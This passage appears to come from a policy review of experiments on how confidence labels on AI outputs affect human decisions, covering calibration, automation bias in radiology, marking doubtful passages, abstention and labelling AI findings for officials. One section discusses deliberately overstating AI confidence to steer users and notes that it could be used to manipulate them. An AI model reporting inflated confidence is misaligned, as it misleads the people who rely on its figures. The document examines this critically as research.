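The clearest improvement in accuracy comes from *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 445 people each made one of three kinds of prediction: whether someone had a high income, whether a borrower was a good credit risk, or whether a student would pass. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a chart of its certainty. Everyone learned the right answer after each of 40 cases.

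Marusich and colleagues found that seeing the AI's prediction made people much more accurate, and that also seeing its uncertainty made them slightly more accurate still. They report the size of the second gain only in a graph, but judging by their test statistics, it was about a quarter as large as the first. The second gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), although they had predicted it in advance. People who saw the uncertainty were also better at knowing when their own final answers were right, and they took no longer to decide.

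Another experiment with 600 people compared four ways of drawing the same information, including a dial with a needle and a dot plot. None was significantly better than the others. Showing people a spread of plausible probabilities instead of a single one also made no difference, so a developer probably gains little by adding detail to a label that is already accurate.

The labels in these experiments were better than a working system could guarantee. To estimate the AI's uncertainty about a case, the researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of it and measured how much the AI's predictions varied. They checked these estimates against the true answers before showing them to anyone. They write that relying on this method without knowing the answers would be "reckless and naive". The study is good evidence that people can use excellent labels, but developers can't assume that ordinary labels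 will have the same effect.

Even with excellent labels, hardly any volunteers beat the AI. Of the 150 who saw predictions alone, 2 were more accurate than the predictions they received, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw the AI's uncertainty. The other 141 in that second group could have done at least as well by copying the AI every time. This is unsurprising, since the AI and the volunteers had the same facts about each case.

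### Does calibration change what people do?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act differently when an AI's probabilities are better calibrated. In one task, 150 people saw a forecast chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as bank officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the chance that the borrower would repay. Different groups saw the raw output of a neural network, a recalibrated version or one of several alternatives.

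Recalibration cut the average calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. It hardly affected how closely people's actions followed the probabilities, and it did not affect how much they said they trusted the system.

However, this test could not have shown most of the benefits of calibration. Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between the probabilities and people's ratings. Recalibration changed the numbers but kept them in the same order, so someone who became more likely to cancel as the chance of rain rose would have a similar correlation either way. Calibration is valuable because it helps people act at the right probability. A couple who should move their wedding indoors when the chance of rain exceeds 30% will choose wrongly if the system shows 20% on days when the real chance is 35%, but this mistake would barely affect the correlation.

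The researchers also tried a correction based on prospect theory, which holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. With the researchers' settings, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. They therefore made the calibrated probabilities more extreme to offset this distortion. This version produced the highest correlation in both tasks, though for loans it was not significantly better than applying the same correction to the raw output.

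That may mean people understood the probabilities better. But the correction also pushes the numbers towards 0% and 100%, which makes them easier to tell apart and might raise the correlation by itself. Using the correction in an official report would be risky, because the researchers' formula turns a true 70% into about 85%. An official who needs 75% certainty before acting, and who takes the number at face value, would act when she should not. Anyone who checked the system's record would conclude that it was overconfident.

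### Labels on chatbot answers

Most of this evidence comes from simple predictions with two possible outcomes, but a chatbot's answer may contain several claims and steps of reasoning, some much better supported than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing this to 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, an older, small model whose answers were wrong half the time. They could also follow links in the AI's answer or search the web.

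| What people saw | Final answers right |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 65.7% |
| Words shaded by how uncertain the model was about each one | 64.8% |
| A percentage for each step of the argument | 64.6% |
| One percentage for the whole answer | 61.7% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With 384 answers in each group, the margin of error on a comparison is at least seven percentage points, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

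The lack of benefit needs a different explanation here, because these volunteers could improve on the AI's answers. Copying the AI would have given them 50%, and every group did much better than that, presumably helped by the links and searches. The most likely cause is the labels. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty figures, because they wanted to reproduce current practice, and they suspect that the figures were overconfident. The experiment is therefore a realistic test of the labels a developer can easily produce, but a poor test of accurate ones.

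The study also points to a possible drawback. People who saw a percentage for each step of the argument followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. Some apparently relied on the percentages instead of checking. That would be sensible if the percentages were accurate, since it would save time on sound answers, but inaccurate percentages would discourage the checking that made people more accurate than the AI. The shaded words raised the share of answers on which people agreed with the AI from 67% to 73% without making people more accurate.

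The wording of a hedge may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI began with "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal hedge like "there is uncertainty, but..." worked less well. Institutional reports tend to use impersonal wording, so an agency that copies its house style into AI labels could make them less effective. Before switching to first-person hedges, the agency would have to check that they don't also make readers rely less on right answers.

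### Results across many studies

Results from single experiments depend heavily on the task, so summaries of many experiments are useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI against the better of the people alone or the AI alone. The published version draws on 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers work. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. Combinations did better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

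According to a summary in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), neither showing the AI's confidence nor showing explanations accounted for why some experiments had better results than others. This is weak evidence against accurate labels, because the experiments differed in many other ways that could have hidden a benefit, and a comparison of this kind can group excellent confidence figures with poor ones. It also uses a demanding standard that even helpful labels can fail to meet. Marusich and colleagues' labels improved people's decisions, but nearly everyone who used them still did no better than the AI alone.

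The average has not improved with newer research. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a successor to this review in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the results and update the totals with very little human help. As of October 2026, it estimated the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall probably grows as AI systems improve, because people who override a more accurate system are more often overriding a right answer.

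If an organisation's AI system is already more accurate than its staff, it is therefore doubtful that confidence labels will help staff decide when to overrule it. The labels are probably more useful for choosing which answers an expert should review.

### Fitting the label to the user's own confidence

Even an expert with useful private knowledge can find a calibrated label hard to use, because she has to combine it with her own opinion. A sensible decision rule would have her act more readily as either her own confidence or the AI's rises. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that in some situations no such rule leads to the best decisions, even if the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

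In an invented example, an official reads 200 findings and forms her own view of each before she sees the AI's confidence label, which is either 60% or 80%.

| AI's label | Her own view | Findings | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Doubtful | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 60% | Confident | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| 80% | Doubtful | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| 80% | Confident | 60 | 42 | 70% |

The labels are perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 findings labelled 60% are true, as are 80 of the 100 labelled 80%. Her own judgement is also informative, because 78% of the findings she is confident in are true, compared with 62% of those she doubts. But only 70% of the findings that both she and the AI are confident in are true. This could happen if her confidence sometimes comes from a good source of her own and sometimes from the same misleading press reports the AI read.

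With her three-to-one stakes, she should act only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. Only the two middle rows meet that threshold, and acting on them alone would gain 56 units. No sensible rule would select just those rows, because if she acts on an 80% label when she is doubtful, she will surely also act on one when she is confident. The best she can do is act on the last three rows, which gains 44 units. Acting on every 80% label regardless of her own view gains 20.

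The problem disappears if the developer first asks her how confident she is in each finding, then calibrates the AI's figures separately for the findings she doubts and those she is confident about. The four rows would then carry the labels 40%, 90%, 95% and 70%, and she could act on everything above 75% and gain the full 56 units. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the property that makes this possible "human-alignment", which means that the chance of being right never falls when the AI's confidence or the person's own confidence rises. They prove that calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence is enough to achieve it.

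*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea with a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. The player then saw an AI's estimate of the chance of red and could change the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for the three main groups, but the researchers controlled which cards the players saw. In the badly aligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the AI's estimate implied, they showed the player too many black ones, and vice versa. The players' own impressions therefore misled them in the same cases where the AI's estimate was off.

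The researchers counted how often players' final guess was the more common colour in the pile. When the first guess was wrong, the two better-aligned groups switched to the right colour more often than the badly aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. A fourth group played the badly aligned game with corrected AI estimates, calibrated separately for four levels of confidence using data from 302 other players. The correction reduced the worst misalignment from 20 percentage points to 12 but raised the share of good final guesses by only about two points.

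The theory probably explains only part of the 15-point difference. The researchers calculated the best score a sensible player could have achieved, and it was almost the same for every group. The well-aligned AI seems to have helped mainly by making it easier for players to work out when to follow it. The two-point gain is a better guide to what a developer could achieve, because a developer can change the AI's figures but not the user's own evidence. Even that gain requires a lot of data on how confident users are and how often they are right. An organisation could collect this data for a team that handles hundreds of similar cases, but hardly for a minister with one unusual decision.

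An organisation can also try to make the user's confidence more accurate, instead of the AI's. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, point out that people weigh an AI's confidence against their own, which is often wrong. They dismiss good advice when they are overconfident and accept bad advice when they are underconfident. An accurate label on the AI's advice doesn't correct how people misjudge themselves.

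In tests without AI, two of three remedies brought people's confidence closer to their actual accuracy: asking them to think of reasons why they might be wrong, and giving them feedback on how well calibrated they were. The third, asking them to treat each judgement as a bet, was not shown to have this effect. Thinking of opposing reasons was tiring and people liked it less, so feedback looks more practical for staff who make many judgements.

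When Ma and colleagues gave people an AI adviser, those whose self-confidence was better calibrated made more accurate decisions. They rejected fewer of the AI's right answers but accepted just as many of its wrong ones. A plausible reason is that people who learn their own limits find it easier to defer to good advice, but still need to know the subject to spot a bad answer.

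## When do people ignore confidence labels or trust them too much?

When people see both an AI system's overall accuracy and its confidence in each answer, they tend to act on the accuracy figure. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, asked 1,224 American online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Each worker made a prediction, saw a model's prediction with its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The model's confidence was always between 50% and 80% for some workers and always above 80% for others. The researchers also told some workers that the model had been right on 60% of earlier cases, and others that it had been right on 90%.

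Half the workers had a model that got only 55% of the first 20 cases right, though they did not know this yet. Among these workers, higher confidence raised their estimates of the chance that a prediction was right by 7.2 percentage points but had no reliable effect on how often they followed the prediction. Higher stated accuracy raised those estimates by only 2.7 points, but it made workers who had first disagreed with the model 5.5 points more likely to switch to its answer. After 20 cases, all the workers learned their model's accuracy so far, either 55% or 95%. From then on, this record had a larger effect than confidence on how often they followed the model and how much they said they trusted it.

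Confidence therefore changed people's estimates more than their decisions. People may have repeated the figure they had just seen, since they had to enter their own estimate on the same scale. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that relying so heavily on 20 cases may be irrational. That seems too harsh, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% would get at least 19 of 20 cases right only about once in 2,000 times.

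Each worker in the experiment saw only high figures or only low ones, so it does not show that people ignore differences in confidence between answers. In Zhang and colleagues' census experiment, each person saw both, and people followed the AI more when its confidence was above 80%. It is safer to conclude that a high accuracy figure on the first page of an AI report will affect how readers treat every finding in it, including the doubtful ones.

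### Rejecting confident accusations

High confidence can even seem to make people less willing to accept an AI's judgment. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people written statements, half of them false, about events such as operations and car accidents. A fictitious AI lie detector rated each statement from −50 (very confident it was a lie) to +50 (very confident it was true), and participants rated the statements on the same scale. The more confident the AI's rating was, the further people's ratings were from it, especially when the AI rated a statement as a lie.

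Much of this pattern would appear even if people ignored the AI. Someone who always answered 0 would be 5 points from a rating of −5 and 45 points from a rating of −45. The researchers also assigned confidence at random, so the detector's high-confidence ratings were no more likely to be right than its low-confidence ones. In half the experiment, the detector was right only 54% of the time, so moving its extreme ratings towards the middle was sensible.

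People's reluctance to accept accusations of lying is harder to dismiss. On average, they moved 19 points from the AI's rating towards "true" when it called a statement a lie, but only 5 points towards "lie" when it called a statement true. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and know that a false accusation has social consequences. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also moved further from its ratings.

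This caution made people less accurate. With a detector that was right 89% of the time, people's ratings separated lies from truths with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone. An agency that uses AI to flag suspected fraud should therefore expect staff to reject some correct accusations, even those with high-confidence labels.

### Labels that people see every day

People may stop noticing a label they see constantly (habituation) or start to dismiss warnings after seeing too many false or trivial ones (alert fatigue). Either could make a label that worked well in a short experiment less effective over time. Rechkemmer and Yin's workers typically spent 17 minutes on the task, and Loconte and colleagues' participants 16 minutes. Nizri and colleagues compared people's trust in an AI's probabilities at the start and end of 20 scenarios, with the true outcome shown each time, and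 found no significant change. This result is only weak evidence of how an official would respond after reading AI reports every week for a year.

Readers may reasonably stop looking at a confidence label that rarely changes. In the document search described earlier, a three-level label would have been High for 118 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 123 answers, so a reader would have seen a different label only about once in 25 answers.

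Frequent warnings can also lead staff to ignore them. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a flagged claim, and catching an error saves an hour. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one flagged claim in six is wrong. A developer who cautiously flags every slightly doubtful claim could easily push the share below that. Staff would then be right to skip the flags, though they would miss the few real errors among the flagged claims.

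### Wrong labels that few people notice

People often take inaccurate confidence figures at face value. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 126 people judged whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

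After ten photos without feedback, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated. They then judged 30 more.

| AI's average confidence | People who noticed the error | AI advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |

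Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem, and most thought the AI's confidence was about right. On the researchers' measures, the overconfident AI raised over-reliance by 13 percentage points compared with the well-calibrated one, and the underconfident AI raised under-reliance by 10. Either error cut the benefit of the advice by roughly two-fifths.

Most participants were using the labels as intended. People without AI got about 65% of these photos right, so an AI that reports 60% confidence looks slightly worse than their own judgement, and one that reports 80% looks much better. But the AI's confidence figures were wrong, and participants couldn't easily tell without feedback.

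This is better evidence for the value of calibration than Nizri and colleagues' experiment, which did not measure whether people's decisions improved. It is also worrying, because ten points is a modest error and Sol's stated confidence in the document search was 16 to 19 points too high.

### A professional scale on a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions, even over better evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported a strong bias among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

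| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The least experienced group was also the most likely to be misled into rating an image as more suspicious than it was.

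Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, so some of the 12 images may have been hard to read anyway. Ten correct suggestions in a row may also have led the radiologists to trust the AI more than its 30% error rate justified.

This is the closest test of whether a familiar professional label makes a wrong AI output more convincing, but it does not settle the question. A BI-RADS category is the AI's answer, not a rating of how much to trust that answer. No group saw the same wrong suggestions in plain words, so we can't tell how much the official scale added. A direct test for evidence grades would show doctors the same wrong AI grade in GRADE's wording and in neutral wording, and count how often they accept each.

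A later experiment did compare radiology readers with and without AI. In July 2026, a University of Nottingham team reported that ten readers had examined mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). The readers worked for England's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*). The final analysis covered 60 cases. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

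Wrong marks on healthy breasts did not cause the same harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases with AI, up from 21% without it. The tool scored how suspicious each area was out of 100 and marked those scoring 10 or more. In one healthy case with scores of 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores plausibly reassured them. If so, the scores were a useful confidence label for marked areas, while readers treated unmarked areas as safe.

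Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at the cancers the AI had missed slightly less than when they worked alone (0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47). That small drop seems unlikely to explain the whole fall in detection, so readers probably also judged what they saw differently. The AI's suggestions were wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, so the experiment shows how AI errors affect readers but not how often they occur in practice.

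Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable could reduce automation bias. Li and colleagues' results suggest that these probabilities will help only if they are accurate.

### Overstating confidence on purpose

If people follow good AI advice too rarely, a developer could raise the confidence figures to persuade them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this in *Uncalibrated models can improve human-AI collaboration* (2022). According to Nizri and colleagues, people who saw an AI overstate its confidence made more accurate final decisions and felt surer of them. The result held across several tasks, and simulations supported it.

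Li and colleagues found the opposite: their overconfident AI helped people less than the well-calibrated one. The results probably differ because the users in their task had more to contribute. The AI was only about five points more accurate than people alone, so persuading them to follow it more often also made them give up right answers of their own. Overstatement is most likely to help when the AI is much better than its users and they still resist its advice.

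No single adjustment to the labels suits every reader. Suppose the official with the three-to-one stakes, who needs a 75% chance of being right before she acts, subtracts ten points from any AI figure. She will ignore answers labelled 80%, although acting on 100 of them would gain her 20 units. If the developer adds ten points to every label, she will act on them. But a colleague who has the same stakes and takes the figures at face value will then act on answers labelled 80% that have only a 70% chance of being right, and he will lose 20 units on every 100 of them.

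Li and colleagues also object that a company with a stake in the outcome could use the same technique to push users into choices that harm them. They leave open whether well-meant adjustment should be allowed and call for an industry standard. The case against adjustment is strong for reports to officials, because the writer rarely knows how each reader discounts AI figures and an official who is accountable for a decision needs to know the real odds. If staff follow a good system too rarely, the organisation can tell them openly how often overruling it has made results worse.

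### Telling users that the labels are wrong

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues tested whether warnings about miscalibration would help. Participants read a statement that their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. During practice, they also learned the correct answer after each photo and, at the end, saw the AI's overall accuracy.

When warned, about three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, but their decisions hardly improved. People with the overconfident AI adopted 46% of its advice, compared with 70% without the warning. They accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, and their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was statistically indistinguishable from the 7.2 points without the warning. With the underconfident AI, the gain was 7.0 points with the warning and 6.5 without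 it. The well-calibrated AI still gave the largest gain, at 12.5 points.

Users of the underconfident AI trusted its predictions less than users of the well-calibrated AI trusted theirs, although both AIs were right equally often. They should have followed it more, because they had just learned that it was better than its figures suggested. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by social rules, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill.

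The wording of the warning may have worsened the results for users of the overconfident AI. Its example described an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. Anyone who applied the example literally would have corrected too far. The wording cannot explain why users of the underconfident AI barely corrected at all.

A developer who knows the size of the error should therefore correct the numbers before anyone sees them, instead of asking readers to. The experiment also counts against deliberate overstatement, because users who discover it may start rejecting good advice.

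### Showing several answers, or the parts behind one

A single percentage doesn't show which other answer might be right if the AI is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested a display that gave the AI's probability for every option in a multiple-choice question. One experiment used visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing panel of a pattern, and another used logic questions from the US law school entrance exam. The AI answered 60% of the questions correctly in both experiments, and 20 people used each version of the display.

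| What people saw with the AI's answer | Puzzles: accepted right answers | Puzzles: corrected wrong answers | Logic: accepted right answers | Logic: corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of every option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the puzzles, people who saw the probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors as people who saw the explanations, but the groups were so small that the differences between displays were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, the probabilities did not help. People who saw them got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. People who read an explanation got 72.5% right, clearly better than any other group and better than the AI alone.

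The explanations probably helped because people could check a verbal argument against the question. A written account of a visual pattern is harder to check. By contrast, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations on exam and trivia questions raised trust without helping people judge the answers, mostly because readers lacked the facts to test the explanations. In an AI report, an argument that readers can follow from supplied evidence may therefore help them more than a spread of probabilities. But even with the explanations that helped, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

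Developers can also show the separate assessments behind an answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. Everyone saw an AI's overall verdict. Half also saw one verdict based only on the photos and another based only on the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed.

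When people saw the partial verdicts, they accepted right advice more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but overruled wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The effect came from the cars on which the partial verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, people did not become much more cautious and decided much as they would have without seeing them.

Trusting agreement was understandable because two assessments based on different evidence usually support each other, but the researchers had deliberately designed the study so that they did not. The failure to react to disagreement matters more for AI reports, since a developer may want to ask a model the same question several times and show readers how far the answers agree. Having software lower the confidence label when the answers conflict is probably safer than relying on readers to notice.

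The experiment also shows how a display can raise accuracy without helping people spot the AI's errors. Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of cases, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. So anything that made them follow it more often, including written explanations, tended to improve their scores.

### Marking the doubtful passages

A single label on a long AI report does not help the reader find a weak claim among many sound ones. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that marks specific doubtful passages, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people read one AI-written text with this system and another in which every sentence had a low, medium or high label. They could check only five items in each text, for instance by opening a Wikipedia page.

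Participants finished in an average of 22 minutes with U-Lens and 29 minutes with the sentence labels. On average, they wasted 0.13 of their five checks on correct passages with U-Lens, compared with 1.75 with the labels. Several said the labels marked too many sentences to show them where to begin. Thirteen said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a birthplace. Participants judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant.

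These results depend on the quality of the marks. With U-Lens, 92% of the passages people inspected were worth inspecting, compared with 50% with the sentence labels. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of a better display from the benefit of marking the right passages. If a system marked the wrong passages, people would waste their five checks on them, and the display would make the marks look more authoritative.

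The main drawback of marks is that readers neglect whatever is unmarked. Six of the 18 worried that the marks broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one said there was "no way" they would verify an unmarked sentence. This neglect can be serious, as the mammogram readers missed far more of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. Extra marks also take time to review. The mammogram readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none. A reviewer of an AI report could check a few unmarked claims at random to catch some missed errors and estimate how often the marking fails.

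### Asking for the reader's judgement first

Someone who has already formed a view may be less likely to accept an AI's answer without thinking. Earlier work summarised by Mishra and colleagues found that "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept advice, reduces over-reliance but takes more effort.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is not enough by itself to stop them from trusting it too much. Participants in Li and colleagues' experiments answered every question before they saw the AI's suggestion, and the overconfident AI still misled them. They had no reason to doubt its confidence figures, and a first guess about a photo gave them little basis for questioning an 80% label.

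Answering before seeing the AI's answer may also make people keep wrong answers. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, although they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching by about 42%. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. No comparison group saw the AI's answer immediately, so the experiment does not show how much of this resistance came from answering first.

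The method therefore suits specialists whose own judgement is worth protecting, and decisions where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. It makes less sense for a minister who knows little about the subject, because she would spend effort on a guess and might then defend it.

### Withholding doubtful answers

An AI system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low, which is called abstaining. This helps even people who never read labels. In the first section's example of 200 answers, the official loses 16 units if she acts on all of them. If the system withholds the 40 answers rated Low, she gains 48 units. If it also withholds the 60 rated Moderate, she gains 60, the same as if she had used the labels herself.

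However, she never sees the 56 right answers among the 100 withheld. The developer also has to guess how much she loses on a wrong answer. For a reader who loses only one unit on each, withholding the Low answers raises the total from 92 units to 104, but withholding the Moderate ones as well lowers it to 80. Labels let each reader choose her own cut-off, whereas abstention requires the developer to choose one for everybody.

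Cohen and colleagues calculated how a related policy would have performed on their visual puzzles. The policy used the AI's answer when the AI's top choice was well ahead of its second choice, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have got 69.5% right, compared with 60.5% when the same people made every decision themselves. This estimate comes from existing answers, so the gain still needs to be tested with new users. The gain also came from letting the AI decide every case where it was confident, which few governments would accept for serious decisions.

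When a system declines to answer a question, its report must say so. If the report silently omits a doubtful finding, the reader may assume that the system checked and found nothing, much as the mammogram readers seem to have treated unmarked areas as clear. Stating that the system could not answer avoids that mistake, and naming a source that might settle the question gives the reader something to do next.

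## How could AI findings be labelled for senior officials?

Senior officials usually meet an AI finding inside an assessment written by an analyst, so somebody has to turn the system's error rates into a few words that a minister can use. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to study how analysts should do this. The resulting report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and on a tabletop exercise about election security with 16 senior officials from across government. In the exercise, the senior officials received assessments based on the output of an invented but plausible classifier (an AI system that sorts items into categories)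 and discussed what they would decide.

### How the officials treated AI findings

The officials questioned the AI findings much harder than they normally question other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could inspect, and they wanted other sources to confirm its output. They trusted AI more to spot that something had happened than to explain why. An AI finding was enough for them to start an investigation or decide where to look next, but not enough on its own for high-stakes action.

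Participants varied widely in how much technical detail they wanted. A minority asked about the model's training, testing and past use. Those with technical expertise led the conversation, which shut the others out of parts of it. One participant knew too little about AI to feel confident making a decision. Another would have needed to discuss the model with an expert before making a policy decision.

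The exercise is good evidence of what officials ask for, but it did not test whether any label improved their decisions. Hughes and colleagues also warn that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Extra scrutiny also does not mean that officials trust each finding as much as its reliability warrants. Officials who doubt all AI findings equally will reject good ones along with bad ones, and asking for corroboration helps only if it arrives before the decision.

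### From error rates to a yardstick term

Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts simplify the technical information in stages:

1. Analysts start with technical measures of the model. These include its error rates, its precision (the share of its flags that are right) and its recall (the share of true cases that it catches), as well as where the model and its training data came from.
2. They reduce these measures to two: the model's accuracy and its consistency in the past.
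3. They combine those two into a single "statistical confidence" rating.
4. They use this rating to help choose a term from the Probability Yardstick, the British likelihood scale, and to write the statement of analytic confidence that goes with it.

The minister sees only the result of the last stage. This fits how British officials already read assessments, since they have little time and analysts expect them to take the ratings at face value. One interviewee thought a report had gone wrong if its reader needed any skill to interpret it.

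The middle step of the chain is weak because it uses a model's overall accuracy and consistency to choose a yardstick term for a particular claim. The same model can justify very different terms for different claims.

### One classifier, two labels

In this invented example, a classifier judges whether social media accounts belong to a foreign influence campaign. It flags 90% of the accounts that do and 10% of those that don't. Analysts first run it on 1,000 accounts that investigators already suspect, of which 40% belong to the campaign, and then on 1,000 accounts drawn from all those posting about an election, of which 5% belong to it.

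| | Accounts already under suspicion | General screening |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts among the 1,000 | 400 | 50 |
| Rightly flagged | 360 | 45 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 86% | 32% |
| American term for a flagged account | Very likely | Unlikely |
| Campaign accounts among the unflagged | 7% | 0.6% |

The classifier sorts 900 of the 1,000 accounts correctly in both cases, so its accuracy rating would be the same. But a flagged account is "very likely" to belong to the campaign in the first case and "unlikely" to in the second.

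The difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of true cases among the items searched. A campaign account is nine times as likely to be flagged as an innocent one, so a flag multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a campaign by nine. Those odds rise from 2:3 to 6:1 among the suspected accounts, but only from 1:19 to 9:19 in the general screening.

The official with the three-to-one stakes would gain 180 units by acting on every flag among the suspected accounts, but lose 240 by doing the same in the general screening. A "90% accurate" label would encourage her to act in both cases.

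Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on the base rate. A precision of 86% in tests on suspected accounts therefore doesn't apply to the general screening, and analysts have to recalculate it for each use. Precision also depends on the cut-off for flagging an account. If analysts set the classifier to flag only the clearest cases, it might catch 60% of campaign accounts and wrongly flag 1% of the others. In the general screening, 76% of its flags would be right, which counts as "likely" on the American scale, but it would miss 20 campaign accounts instead of five.

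The same arithmetic supports the officials' wish for corroboration. Suppose a second source has the same error rates as the classifier, makes its mistakes independently and also flags an account that the classifier flagged in the general screening. The odds that the account belongs to the campaign rise ninefold again, taking the probability from 32% to 81%. But if the second source is another model trained on the same data, it may repeat the classifier's mistakes and add very little evidence.

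### Why likelihood and evidence quality need separate ratings

The 32% figure is only as reliable as the 5% base rate used to calculate it. If nobody has counted the campaign accounts among ordinary users, the true base rate might be anywhere from 2% to 10%, and the chance that a flag is right might be anywhere from 16% to 50%. On the American scale, that range runs from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance".

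The same probability can rest on very different grounds. Two analysts might both write "unlikely", one after guessing the base rate and the other after checking a large sample by hand. The first should report low confidence, while the second could report high confidence.

The proposed chain blurs the distinction between likelihood and confidence, because one statistical confidence rating feeds into both the yardstick's likelihood term and the confidence statement. A poor rating could lower both, and the reader would count the same weakness twice. It would be better to base the likelihood term on the error rates and the base rate, and the confidence statement on the quality of the tests, the origin of the training data and the model's past consistency.

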